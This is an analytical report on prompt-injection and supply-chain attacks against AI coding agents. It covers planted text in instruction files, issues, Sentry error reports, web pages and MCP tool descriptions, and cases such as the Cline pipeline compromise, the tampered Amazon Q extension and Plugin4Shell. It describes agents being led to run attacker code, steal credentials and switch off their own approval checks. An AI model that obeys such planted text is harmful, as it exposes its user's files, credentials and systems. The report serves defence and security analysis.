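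Even rare failures become likely over many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. Text planted in a popular package may reach thousands of agents with no extra work by the attacker. Whether such a low failure rate is acceptable depends on what each agent can access. It may be fine for an agent working on a disposable copy of a project, but one successful attack on an agent with PocketOS's token could have erased the company's live data.

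## How planted text reaches an agent on a developer's machine

An attacker usually can't type into somebody else's coding agent, so they have to write somewhere the agent will read. Researchers have published attacks through each of the channels below. (An issue is a bug report or request that someone files with a software project, and a pull request is a change that someone proposes to its code.)

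| Channel | Who can write there | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files | Contributors to the project, and people who share such files online | The harness loads them automatically |
| Other files in a repository | The project's owner and contributors, and the authors of packages it uses | The agent needs them to do the work |
| Issues and pull requests | Anyone with an account, if the project is public; otherwise anyone with access to it | The user asks for a fix or a review |
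| Error reports | In some systems, anyone at all | The user asks the agent to fix a crash |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or leave a comment on one | The agent looks up documentation |
| MCP tool descriptions and results | Whoever runs the server, and whoever writes the data it returns | The model needs the descriptions to choose a tool and the results to continue |

The agent usually has the same access as the developer to files, credentials and company systems, while the attacker may only be able to file a bug report.

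### Project instruction files

A project can include a file of instructions for coding agents. The harness adds this file to the model's context, and the model is supposed to follow it, so an instruction planted there looks like legitimate guidance. Developers also download instruction files that other people share online.

Liu and colleagues tested 314 planted instructions. They put each one in an instruction file, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot an ordinary task in one of five real codebases, and recorded the commands the assistant ran. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%, and the programming language made little difference. The assistants searched for credentials, created new user accounts, changed login settings and scheduled programs that would give an attacker lasting access.

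The assistants also solved problems for the attacker. One was looking for cloud credentials and, when searching the entire disk proved inefficient, narrowed the search to the user's own folders. Ordinary malware follows a fixed script and may fail on a computer its author did not anticipate, but an attacker can give an agent a general goal and let it work out the details. Removing the assistants' terminal access did not fully solve the problem, because they could still write harmful code that the developer would later run. The researchers tested 2025 versions of both products, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4, so the success rates they measured are a poor guide to current ones.

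A project can also include settings files that the harness reads. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned settings file run code before the user was asked whether to trust the project. This was an ordinary software flaw, since the attacker did not need to influence the model.

Attackers often combine prompt injection with software flaws. In December 2025 A. Marzouk published IDEsaster, a set of more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI code editors and similar tools. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists some of the attacks these vulnerabilities allowed, such as running commands through Cursor and Codex, extracting data through Junie and stealing credentials through Roo Code. In GitHub Copilot, planted text could get the agent to turn off its own requests for approval. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring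 that the user make that change.

Maloyan and Namiot say nobody had previously treated that Copilot setting as important for security. A setting that is safe when only the user can change it may become dangerous once an agent can too. An editor may have many such settings, which probably helps explain why Marzouk found problems in so many products.

### Other files in a repository

An agent has to read a project's files to work on it, and developers often want help with a project because it is unfamiliar. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, which rewards researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration of how an attacker can exploit this. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. By the end, the attacker could type commands on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions.

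The repository contained no malicious code. The harmful part came from elsewhere during setup, so a reviewer or automated scanner would have found nothing wrong with the files. The attacker could then read any passwords and access keys the developer had made available to programs, including those for Amazon's cloud service and GitHub, and could install a way to get back in later. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that source code and browser sessions were also exposed.

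Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, but that is debatable because Claude Code was following the project's setup instructions, as its user had asked, and a developer who followed them by hand would have run the same malicious code. The agent mainly made the attack less likely to be noticed. It ran into an error, applied the project's suggested fix and carried on, while the developer's screen showed two routine status messages.

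Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. They advise developers to treat setup scripts in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code. The advice to developers is sound but makes agents less convenient. Showing everything in advance may fail because the attacker can change the downloaded part at any time. To prevent this, the harness would have to save a copy, show it to the user and then run that same copy.

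Even a file name can carry an attack. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in the Windsurf editor, which added file names to the model's prompt, so a planted name could make the agent send out data without the user doing anything.

### Issues and pull requests

Developers often ask an agent to fix the bug described in an issue or to review a pull request. Someone else usually wrote that text, and the agent reads it while running with the developer's permissions.

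A finding from July 2026 concerned Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that an attacker with access to a single project could hide instructions in a pull request's description that were visible to an agent but not to human reviewers. In a demonstration, a reviewer's agent retrieved confidential wiki pages from another project, which the attacker had no permission to open, and posted them on the pull request for the attacker to read.

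The researchers call this a confused deputy, and it closely resembles Hardy's compiler. Nobody stole a password or broke through Azure's access controls, and the reviewer was entitled to take every action involved.

Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps applied these marks to wiki pages and build pipelines but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft acknowledged the report. Marking the descriptions too would make the attack harder, but the researchers point out that spotlighting does not rule out injection. A credential limited to the project under review would have given firmer protection in this case, because the agent could not have read another project's wiki to copy it, whatever instructions the pull request contained.

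The attacker needed access to one of the company's projects, so only people such as colleagues, contractors or someone who had taken over an account could carry out this attack. Public GitHub projects don't have this barrier. Maloyan and Namiot describe a similar attack in which a stranger files an issue on a public project, and the agent's token gives the agent access to every repository the developer has authorised.

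### Error reports

Sentry is a popular service that collects crash reports from websites and apps. A visitor's browser needs to send these reports, so the key for sending them is public by design, and anyone can use it to submit a false report.

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security announced an attack it named "agentjacking". A developer asks an agent to fix the errors listed in Sentry, and the agent reads a report that an attacker has planted there. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the agent cannot tell whether a report came from a real crash, and it runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges. The attacker could then steal data such as cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

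In controlled tests, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors, some of them at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.

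Tenet also counted 2,388 "exposed" organisations, a figure that appeared in many headlines. Each had a public key that an attacker could use to submit false reports. The figure does not measure how many let coding agents read those reports, so an attacker may have been able to harm far fewer. Tenet sells security for AI agents and benefits if the problem looks large, but Sentry acknowledged that the problem was real.

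Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and instead blocked one specific attack text. The Next Web criticises this as treating a symptom. But Sentry has a reasonable argument, because a service that accepts crash reports from the public cannot easily tell which are genuine. The agent's maker and its user are better placed to limit the damage, since they decide what the agent may do after reading a report. CPO Magazine reports that Tenet has released a free configuration intended to protect agents.

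Tenet published further attacks in August 2026. In one, according to SecurityWeek, Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read a planted report and presented its false fix as Seer's own advice. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. This makes it harder to track which text to trust, because the attacker's instruction reached the coding agent through Sentry's own software.

### Web pages

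Coding agents search the web for documentation and answers to error messages, and anyone can publish a page for them to find. An attacker can target a particular company with a false error report, but if they plant text in a web page, they have to wait for an agent to open it. However, a page that ranks well in search results may reach many agents.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA presented an attack in which text planted on websites led agents to run an attacker's code on developers' machines. NVIDIA says the attack worked because agents are trained to be helpful and also have growing freedom to act. Liu and colleagues cite a similar flaw in versions of Cursor before 2.0, which could visit a malicious site and then run commands without asking the user for approval.

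Several coding products now have a built-in browser, which creates more opportunities for attack. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported in November that researchers had found a class of flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could steal credentials, read files on the computer and get agents to disable their own safeguards. Browsers are designed to keep web pages away from the user's files, but connecting one to an agent that can open those files weakens that separation, even if the browser works as intended.

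### Tool descriptions and results

When a user connects an MCP server, the harness gives the model descriptions of the server's tools to guide when it uses them. Whoever runs the server writes these descriptions, and the user may never see them. Invariant Labs, a security company, showed that instructions in a description could make an agent hand over cloud credentials. The attacker's server did not need permission to read the credentials, because the agent could read them with its own file tools.

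Checking a server before connecting it gives only limited protection. Microsoft (2025) warned that the operator of a hosted server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, so that the tool later does things the approved description didn't mention. Some researchers call this a "rug pull". One proposed fix is for publishers to sign each version of a tool's definition, which would let the harness detect a change. But Maloyan and Namiot concede that a signature shows who published the tool, not what they intend to do with it.

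Tool results pose a different problem, because a legitimate server can return text written by an attacker. The agentjacking attack went through Sentry's MCP server and the Azure attack through Microsoft's, and neither server was malicious. A company that allows only MCP servers from reputable suppliers would have approved both, so it also needs to check who can write the data that each server returns. For a server that reads a public Slack channel, that includes everyone who can post there.

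### What a review of 78 studies can show

Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and classified attacks by how the text arrives, what form it takes, and how long the attack lasts or how far it spreads. Text can arrive directly from the user, indirectly in material such as a repository or web page, or through a protocol such as MCP. It may be a plain command, misleading code or an instruction inside an image. The attack may happen once, persist by changing the agent's settings or memory, or spread itself to other projects and agents. For example, an instruction file that gets an agent to schedule a program to run later is indirect, text-based and persistent.

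The categories overlap, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge, but they are useful for checking what a test has left out. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested many harmful actions but planted all their instructions in one kind of file.

The review's abstract gives a success rate above 85% against state-of-the-art defences when attackers adapt to them, but this figure should be read with care. The main text lists six injection-detection systems that adaptive attacks got past between 78% and 93% of the time. Elsewhere, the review uses "85%+" for the share of attacks in a benchmark called MCPSecBench that compromised at least one product.

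These quantities can differ widely. Suppose researchers try ten attacks on five products and each attack works on exactly one product. The share of attacks that compromised at least one product is 100%, but the average success rate is 20%, because only ten of the 50 combinations of attack and product succeeded.

The large number of studies also makes the figures look better supported than they are. Maloyan and Namiot did not try to replicate the results, and they took their success rates mainly from three sources, including IDEsaster. They report 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction.

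The review is good evidence that the weakness is widespread, since different teams have found it in different products through different channels. But a developer can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed against their own agent. That depends on the version, the settings and the attacker's effort, and an average across many studies hides these differences. Researchers also have more reason to publish attacks that work than attacks that fail. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that published attacks may be a biased sample, but add that the bias could run the other way if skilled attackers keep their successes secret.

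Their ratings of individual products have a similar weakness. In January 2026 they rated Claude Code's overall vulnerability low and Cursor's critical, partly because Claude Code asked for confirmation before sensitive operations. By the end of June, Tenet and 0DIN had both demonstrated attacks on Claude Code. The low rating may have been fair for the default settings, but confirmation offers little protection if the user approves a command that looks routine.

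### Evidence of criminal use

Researchers carried out the attacks described so far. CPO Magazine wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had used agentjacking in a real attack. The best evidence of criminal activity comes from searches of the live web, from underground markets and from attacks on build pipelines.

Google and the security company Forcepoint both published evidence of planted instructions on real websites in April 2026. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint described ten examples, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company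 Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, also documents injections on live pages.

Such discoveries prove that people are trying the technique, but not, by themselves, that any agent obeyed. Many of the pages could be aimed at chatbots or ad-screening systems.

Criminals also seem to expect to profit from the technique. In July, Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that the security company Proofpoint had found people developing and selling injection tools on closed criminal forums. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Advertisements, especially on criminal forums, are weak evidence that a tool works, but an attacker would not need much money or expertise to try one.

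The evidence closest to coding agents on laptops is ambiguous. In June, Microsoft (2026) described someone planting instructions in issues on a copy of a major open-source project, where an AI system handled new issues automatically. Microsoft believes this person was testing which instructions worked before disclosing or exploiting them, so they may have been a researcher. Attackers have gone further with build pipelines. RyotaK (2026) writes in *Poisoning Claude Code* that attackers had already exploited variants of the pipeline weaknesses described there. Malicious skills have also appeared in public collections.

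There is much less public evidence of criminals hijacking an agent on a developer's own machine through an issue, an error report or a web page. Criminals may rarely do it, perhaps because stolen passwords and ordinary malware still work well enough. Or victims may not notice, because the agent acts under the developer's name and permissions, so the attack may look like normal work in the logs.

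## Build pipelines, plugins and skills

Stealing a build pipeline's publishing credentials can let an attacker reach everyone who uses the software, while hijacking an agent on a laptop gives them only one developer's access. Thousands of agents may also install the same compromised plugin or skill.

### How a job that read issues exposed Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or a terminal. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up an automated job on GitHub in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude had permission to run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

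The job could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the first job could tamper with those files, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

Those credentials could do more than publish test versions, as the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection*. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie each token to a publisher, so a token for the test extension could also publish the finished one. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for test and finished versions. An attacker with the test credentials could therefore have sent an update to all users of Cline, which had recently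 celebrated 5 million installs.

Khan tried the first step on his own copy of the project, and the agent followed his planted instructions every time. He reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Over the next five weeks he emailed Cline's security address and one of its developers and messaged its chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

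Publishing details of an unfixed flaw is risky because it also informs attackers. Somebody may already have found this one before Khan published. He had noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of a tool he had released to demonstrate this kind of attack. The day after he published, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens.

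Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, leaving another active, but the management page it used to check showed no active tokens. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's terminal program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate personal agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token. The attacker did not alter the editor extensions.

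Cline removed the vulnerable job on the day of the disclosure, so Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is a little misleading when it describes the attacker as exploiting the same flaw eight days later. If the token came from that flaw, as Khan presumes, somebody must have stolen it before Cline removed the job. Cline could still have prevented the release by revoking the token properly.

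Cline describes the impact on users as low and says that nobody received malicious code. That seems fair, but only because the attacker chose to install something legitimate. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords from everyone who updated.

### The same weakness at the companies that make the agents

Cline's mistake was not unusual. The security company Aikido had already warned about pipelines that insert public text into an agent's prompt, and said it had found them in real projects. According to Khan, Cline's job had exactly the faulty setup that Aikido described.

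Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar problems in their own GitHub projects. Elad Meged of Novee Security first disclosed the flaws in late July 2026 and demonstrated them at the Black Hat conference in August. According to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), a single malicious issue could be enough to start an attack, and the companies were running their agents with the default settings.

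| Agent | Weakness | What an attacker could do | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Instructions planted in an issue could make the agent run an attacker's code | Read files on the machine running the job and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Released several patches and listed the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | The limits on shell commands and the job's isolation did not hold | Steal credentials and potentially tamper with software that other people install | Rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed what the agent trusts when it runs unattended |
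| Codex (OpenAI) | An attacker's text could end up in an instruction file that later stages of the job read | Keep control of the agent from one stage to the next | Separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted |

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, attributes all three attacks to "trust-handoff failures". In the Codex case, suppose one stage of a job reads a stranger's issue and can write to the project folder. The next stage starts in the same folder and loads the instruction file there, as it would in any project. The stranger's text can therefore become project instructions without anyone at the company approving it.

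These flaws were largely in the harness. A more injection-resistant model would have made the attacks harder to start, but it would not have fixed the faulty isolation or stopped later stages from relying on a file that an earlier stage could change. Approval prompts would not have helped either, because nobody is there to answer them.

The three responses differ in how much they help other organisations. Anthropic's patches protect anyone who installs them, although Anthropic needed more than one round. SC Media reports that after the first flaw, the researchers found another that still let data out. Google changed the product's behaviour for everybody, which broke some existing setups. OpenAI mainly fixed its own project, so other companies have to read the documentation and separate the stages themselves. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that companies with similar multi-stage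 jobs may still be vulnerable.

### Add-ons that arrive as trusted parts of the agent

An issue is obviously text from someone else, but the user chooses to install a plugin, skill or editor extension, and the harness treats its instructions as legitimate guidance. The add-on also normally gets whatever access the agent has. *Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, a company that sells security for agent add-ons, points out that a malicious plugin can therefore reach the user's files and company systems without getting past any further barrier.

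In July 2025, Amazon distributed a tampered version of Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant extension for the VS Code editor. It contained plain-language instructions for an agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the change entered the code on 13 July and went out to users on 17 July. Amazon learned of it from outside researchers on 23 July and released a clean version the next day.

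Accounts of how the attacker got in differ. A Bloomberg column republished by TechCentral, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes a pull request that Amazon approved without spotting the malicious part. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, wrote in its security bulletin that the attacker used an access token to add the code, which the next release included automatically. Both could be true if the pull request was a way to obtain the token. But the first account suggests a careless reviewer, while the second suggests an over-privileged credential and a release that no one checked. AWS had access to the records, so its account is probably more reliable.

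Nobody seems to have lost any files. AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. SC Media reports that the attacker told 404 Media the flaw was deliberate and the code was meant as a warning. Both accounts could be true, since the attacker could have made the syntax error on purpose. In either case, Amazon's checks did not protect its customers. Amazon first mentioned only an "attempted" modification, then acknowledged in a later bulletin that the malicious code had shipped.

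Public collections of skills let attackers reach users without touching a company's code. In early February 2026, Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills (about 12%) among the 2,857 it checked on ClawHub, a public collection for OpenClaw. Nearly all belonged to a single campaign. They posed as useful tools and told people to install another program first, which was malware that stole passwords. The malicious share of downloads may be different, because anyone can upload many skills that hardly anybody installs.

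AIR built and published a malicious skill to test how far it could spread, and says that it gained control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR also reports that attackers could have hijacked 925 skills already in use on 134,000 agents by taking over the repositories that supplied them. As with MCP tools, a skill's contents could change after a user had approved it.

### Plugin4Shell and the reviewed version that never arrived

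Plugin marketplaces have a standard defence against such changes, called pinning. After someone reviews a plugin, the marketplace records the reviewed version's hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of the files. The agent should then install only that snapshot, even if the plugin's author later turns malicious or loses control of the account.

In September 2026 AIR announced that pinning did not work reliably in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code. The agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

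The marketplaces could not fully fix this themselves. They record the right version, but the agent downloads the plugin on the user's machine, so the check has to happen there. A company that had reviewed every plugin and pinned every version could still have been exposed.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's account of the flaw with what the vendors have published. AIR disclosed it to Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in June. Anthropic fixed it that month, and OpenAI had fixed it by August. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by late September, and GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as safe from this kind of change. Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users and does not plan to fix it.

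Anthropic's release notes for the repaired version did not mention the fix. By 18 September no vendor had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number. Many companies decide what to update by reading release notes or running scanners that look for CVE numbers, and neither method would have flagged an old copy of Claude Code.

AIR sells a vetted marketplace for add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But OpenAI's public list of changes includes one that verifies plugin versions, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing at the time, but the victim must already use a plugin from a repository that the attacker controls. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline had the flaw, but AIR doesn't say that anybody attacked them.

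### What differs from older supply-chain attacks

A software supply-chain attack tampers with something many people already trust, such as a shared package, so that they install the attacker's code themselves. Such attacks long predate coding agents, and much of what happened in these cases was familiar. Someone used a stolen token to publish Cline's package. Amazon's update went out automatically. The malicious skills on ClawHub imitated useful ones, as malicious packages have done on other registries. Snyk describes the Cline attack as a new combination of existing techniques.

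Wide access is not new either. As Khan notes, editor extensions already ran with the user's full permissions, and so do most packages that a developer installs by hand. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That is hard to accept given the earlier Amazon Q, Cline and ClawHub cases, unless AIR means only flaws in the installation mechanism itself.

Agents have most clearly changed how attackers reach a project's release pipeline. Attackers used to need an accepted code contribution, a maintainer's account or a mistake in how the pipeline handled proposed changes. Khan argues that an agent with broad tools makes access much easier to get. In Cline's case, an attacker only had to write an issue. Most public projects welcome issues from strangers, and a maintainer who would never run a stranger's code may see no danger in letting an agent read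 a stranger's bug report.

The harmful part of a package can now be instructions in ordinary English rather than code. A conventional program that wipes a disk has to contain code for doing so, which a scanner or reviewer can look for. The tampered Amazon extension didn't need that code because it could instruct an agent to do the wiping. Instructions are also harder to judge than code, because software projects contain so many legitimate ones. But they are less dependable, since the model may refuse or misunderstand them. That may be why the ClawHub campaign used conventional malware and the Cline attacker used a conventional installation script, even though both got in through language models or their add-ons.

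Trent (2026) concludes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that people should treat a coding agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer, rather than as a trusted co-pilot. This rule is sensible for pipeline designers but less helpful to a developer choosing a plugin, who has to trust something to get any work done.

### Keeping publishing credentials away from public text

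The most effective way to protect pipelines is to keep valuable secrets out of any job that reads text from the public. Khan advised Cline to limit its issue-reading agent to reading files and running the GitHub commands it needed, with no shell or permission to edit. Release jobs should not reuse temporary files from other jobs, even though starting fresh adds a few minutes to each release. Test versions should have their own package and credentials, so that a stolen test token cannot publish the real product.

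If Cline had followed this advice, an attacker who took complete control of the agent with a planted instruction could have posted silly replies and mislabelled some bug reports, but could not have affected a release.

Such a job can rarely run without secrets, because it needs a key to pay for the model. In Cline's case, the Anthropic key was the main secret that the job exposed directly. A separate key with a low spending limit would keep the loss small.

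Jobs with separate permissions can also still affect each other if they share files. Cline's two jobs had different permissions but shared temporary files, and the stages in the Codex attack shared a folder. Underhill recommends that companies avoid shared writable folders and treat every file an agent produces as untrusted until it has been checked. Cline went further than Khan had asked and removed its issue-reading agent. It says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell.

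### Signed packages, human approval and slower updates

Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each release job now gets temporary permission to publish, and each version carries a cryptographic statement of the source code and job that produced it. If this had been in place in February, there would have been no long-lived token to steal. Users whose tools checked for the statement could also have noticed a package without one.

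Such a statement, like a signature on an MCP tool, shows only where a package came from. The tampered Amazon extension came from Amazon's own repository and release process, so it could have carried a genuine signature. The same would be true if an attacker got code into Cline's release job and let the job publish the result. The problem in Plugin4Shell is more basic, because a record of the correct version protects users only if the installer compares it with the download.

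A person who must approve each release could catch some of what signatures miss, but the registry itself would have to refuse any version that lacked approval. Cline told Khan that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval, but the person with the stolen token bypassed that process by publishing straight to npm. The approver also needs to see what has changed since the last release. A clear comparison would have shown the one line added to Cline's package, while a few sentences of English among the code of a large extension are easier to miss.

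Users can partly protect themselves by controlling who may add plugin sources and checking which repositories their plugins come from, as Digital Matters advises. They can also wait before installing updates. A one-day delay would have avoided the altered Cline package, which was available for about eight hours, but avoiding the Amazon extension would have required waiting a full week.

But waiting to update also delays security fixes. A developer who held back every update to Claude Code in June would have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw for longer. Developers can avoid this by installing security fixes immediately and delaying other updates, but only if the vendor says which updates contain security fixes.

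## Vibe-coding platforms and personal agents

People got the tampered Cline and Amazon releases by installing or updating software. In February 2026, the BBC reported that security researcher Etizaz Mohsin had taken over one of its reporters' laptops without an installation or update. The reporter had used the vibe-coding platform Orchids to make a game, and Mohsin changed the game's code.

### The Orchids demonstration

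Orchids' agents generate code and run it directly on the customer's computer, according to Hill's *Vibe Coding Platform Security Flaw Allows Zero-Click Hack*. For the demonstration, the reporter used a test project on a spare laptop (ARY News, *Hacker Seized Laptop Through AI App With Zero Clicks*, 2026). Mohsin got into the project and inserted one line of malicious code, which the laptop ran. A new file appeared on the desktop, and the wallpaper changed to a robot skull. The reporter had not clicked a link, downloaded a file or approved anything. With the same access, Mohsin could have read private files, installed spyware or perhaps switched on the camera and microphone.

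The published accounts do not disclose the weakness or show that it was prompt injection. *Cyber* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, says Mohsin hacked the platform to reach and edit the code. That sounds more like an ordinary failure to keep outsiders out of a customer's project than prompt injection.

Orchids ran the game on the reporter's own laptop, so anyone who could edit the project could also run commands on that machine. If the game had run only on Orchids' servers, Mohsin could still have ruined it and perhaps copied its data, but he would have had no obvious way to get into the laptop.

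Mohsin says he tried for weeks to alert Orchids before it replied that it may have "missed" his warnings among the many messages it received. The company, founded in 2025, reportedly had fewer than ten employees and claimed about a million users. Nobody has published a count of how many users were at risk. Orchids does not appear to have replied further or announced a fix, so its customers cannot tell whether it has repaired the flaw.

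### Platform flaws, insecure apps and agent flaws

The fault in such incidents can lie in the platform, in an app the platform generated, or in an agent on the user's own machine. Who can fix it depends largely on where it is. News reports often group all three kinds of incident together as failures of vibe coding.

| Location of the fault | Example | Who is exposed | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
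| The platform | Base44, July 2025 | Potentially every customer at once | The platform's owner, often with one update |
| A generated app | Apps made with Lovable, 2025 | The people whose data the app holds | Usually the app's owner, one app at a time |
| An agent on the user's machine | OpenClaw, early 2026 | The agent's owner, including their files and accounts | The agent's developers, but each owner has to install the update |

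Orchids doesn't fit neatly into one row. The fault was apparently in the platform, but the damage was on the customer's computer.

### Base44

Thousands of enterprises had reportedly used Base44 to build internal apps by the time the website-building company Wix bought it, according to SecurityWeek's *Flaw in Vibe Coding Platform Base44 Exposed Private Enterprise Applications*. In July 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that they could create accounts in other companies' private apps. The platform's registration system did not check whether an app accepted new users, and the only app information it required was an identifier that anyone could find.

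Two of Base44's three privacy settings already let anybody sign up. The flaw therefore mattered most to customers who had chosen the strictest setting, which was supposed to admit only invited people who signed in through their company's login system. Wiz confirmed the problem in several companies' apps, including internal chatbots and HR tools that held personal information, but did not publish a total.

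Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July, and Wix fixed it within 24 hours. Because customers' apps all relied on the same login system, the flaw could expose all of them, but Wix could also fix it without customers having to do anything. Base44 said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to attack customers.

### Insecure apps made with Lovable

Lovable, which has about eight million users, generates web apps that run mostly in the visitor's browser and keep their data in a separate database. Suppose a clinic uses it to make a booking app. The page shows each patient only their own appointments, but a stranger can bypass the page and send requests directly to the database. The database needs its own rules, known as row-level security, about which records each person may read or change. Without them, it will return every patient's appointments to anyone who requests them.

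Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reported finding in March 2025 that Lovable's apps often lacked secure rules of this kind, so strangers could read users' data and insert false records. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of flaws, rates the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, a May 2025 study sampled 1,645 Lovable apps and found that 170, about one in ten, let anyone access personal information.

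Lovable disputes the catalogue entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. A platform can make the apps it generates from now on more secure, but apps already running may stay insecure until someone changes them.

In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in an educational app that Lovable hosted and had featured on its showcase page. The app's login check was backwards, so it gave full access to anonymous visitors and blocked people who had signed in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Khan reported this to Lovable's support service, which closed the ticket without replying, according to The Next Web.

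The problem extends beyond Lovable. The security company Red Access found roughly 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and similar tools, according to a University of Hong Kong notice, *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* (2026). About 5,000 of them, a little over 1%, exposed potentially sensitive data. This is lower than the earlier figure of one in ten, but it doesn't show improvement, because the two studies sampled different things and may have defined exposure differently.

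An insecure app can also endanger other people's agents. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and read messages, and its owner, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for it. Soon after Moltbook launched in January 2026, Wiz found a misconfigured database that exposed 1.5 million login tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to ICAEW. Outsiders could also write to the database, so an attacker could presumably have planted instructions where thousands of agents would read them.

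### Lovable's exposure in April 2026

On 20 April 2026, a researcher announced that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' source code and conversations with the AI. The Next Web lists this alongside the two earlier Lovable cases, but this fault was in the platform itself.

Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that the company had closed off this access during 2025 and accidentally restored it in February 2026 while changing its systems. The exposure lasted from 3 February to 20 April and covered projects marked public. The "48 days" in many headlines are counted from the researcher's report on 3 March, about four weeks after the exposure began by Lovable's account.

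Lovable's first reply, quoted by Sifted, was "To be clear: We did not suffer a data breach". Two days later it called that reply dismissive and thanked the researchers. Several had reported the problem through HackerOne, which handles such reports for Lovable, the first on 22 February. HackerOne's staff closed the reports because Lovable's outdated instructions still described the access as intended.

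According to The Stack, the researcher found a new project protected and an older one open, and concluded that Lovable had knowingly fixed the problem only for new projects. But according to Lovable's timeline, new projects had been private by default since November 2025, which could explain the test result even if Lovable never decided to leave old projects open.

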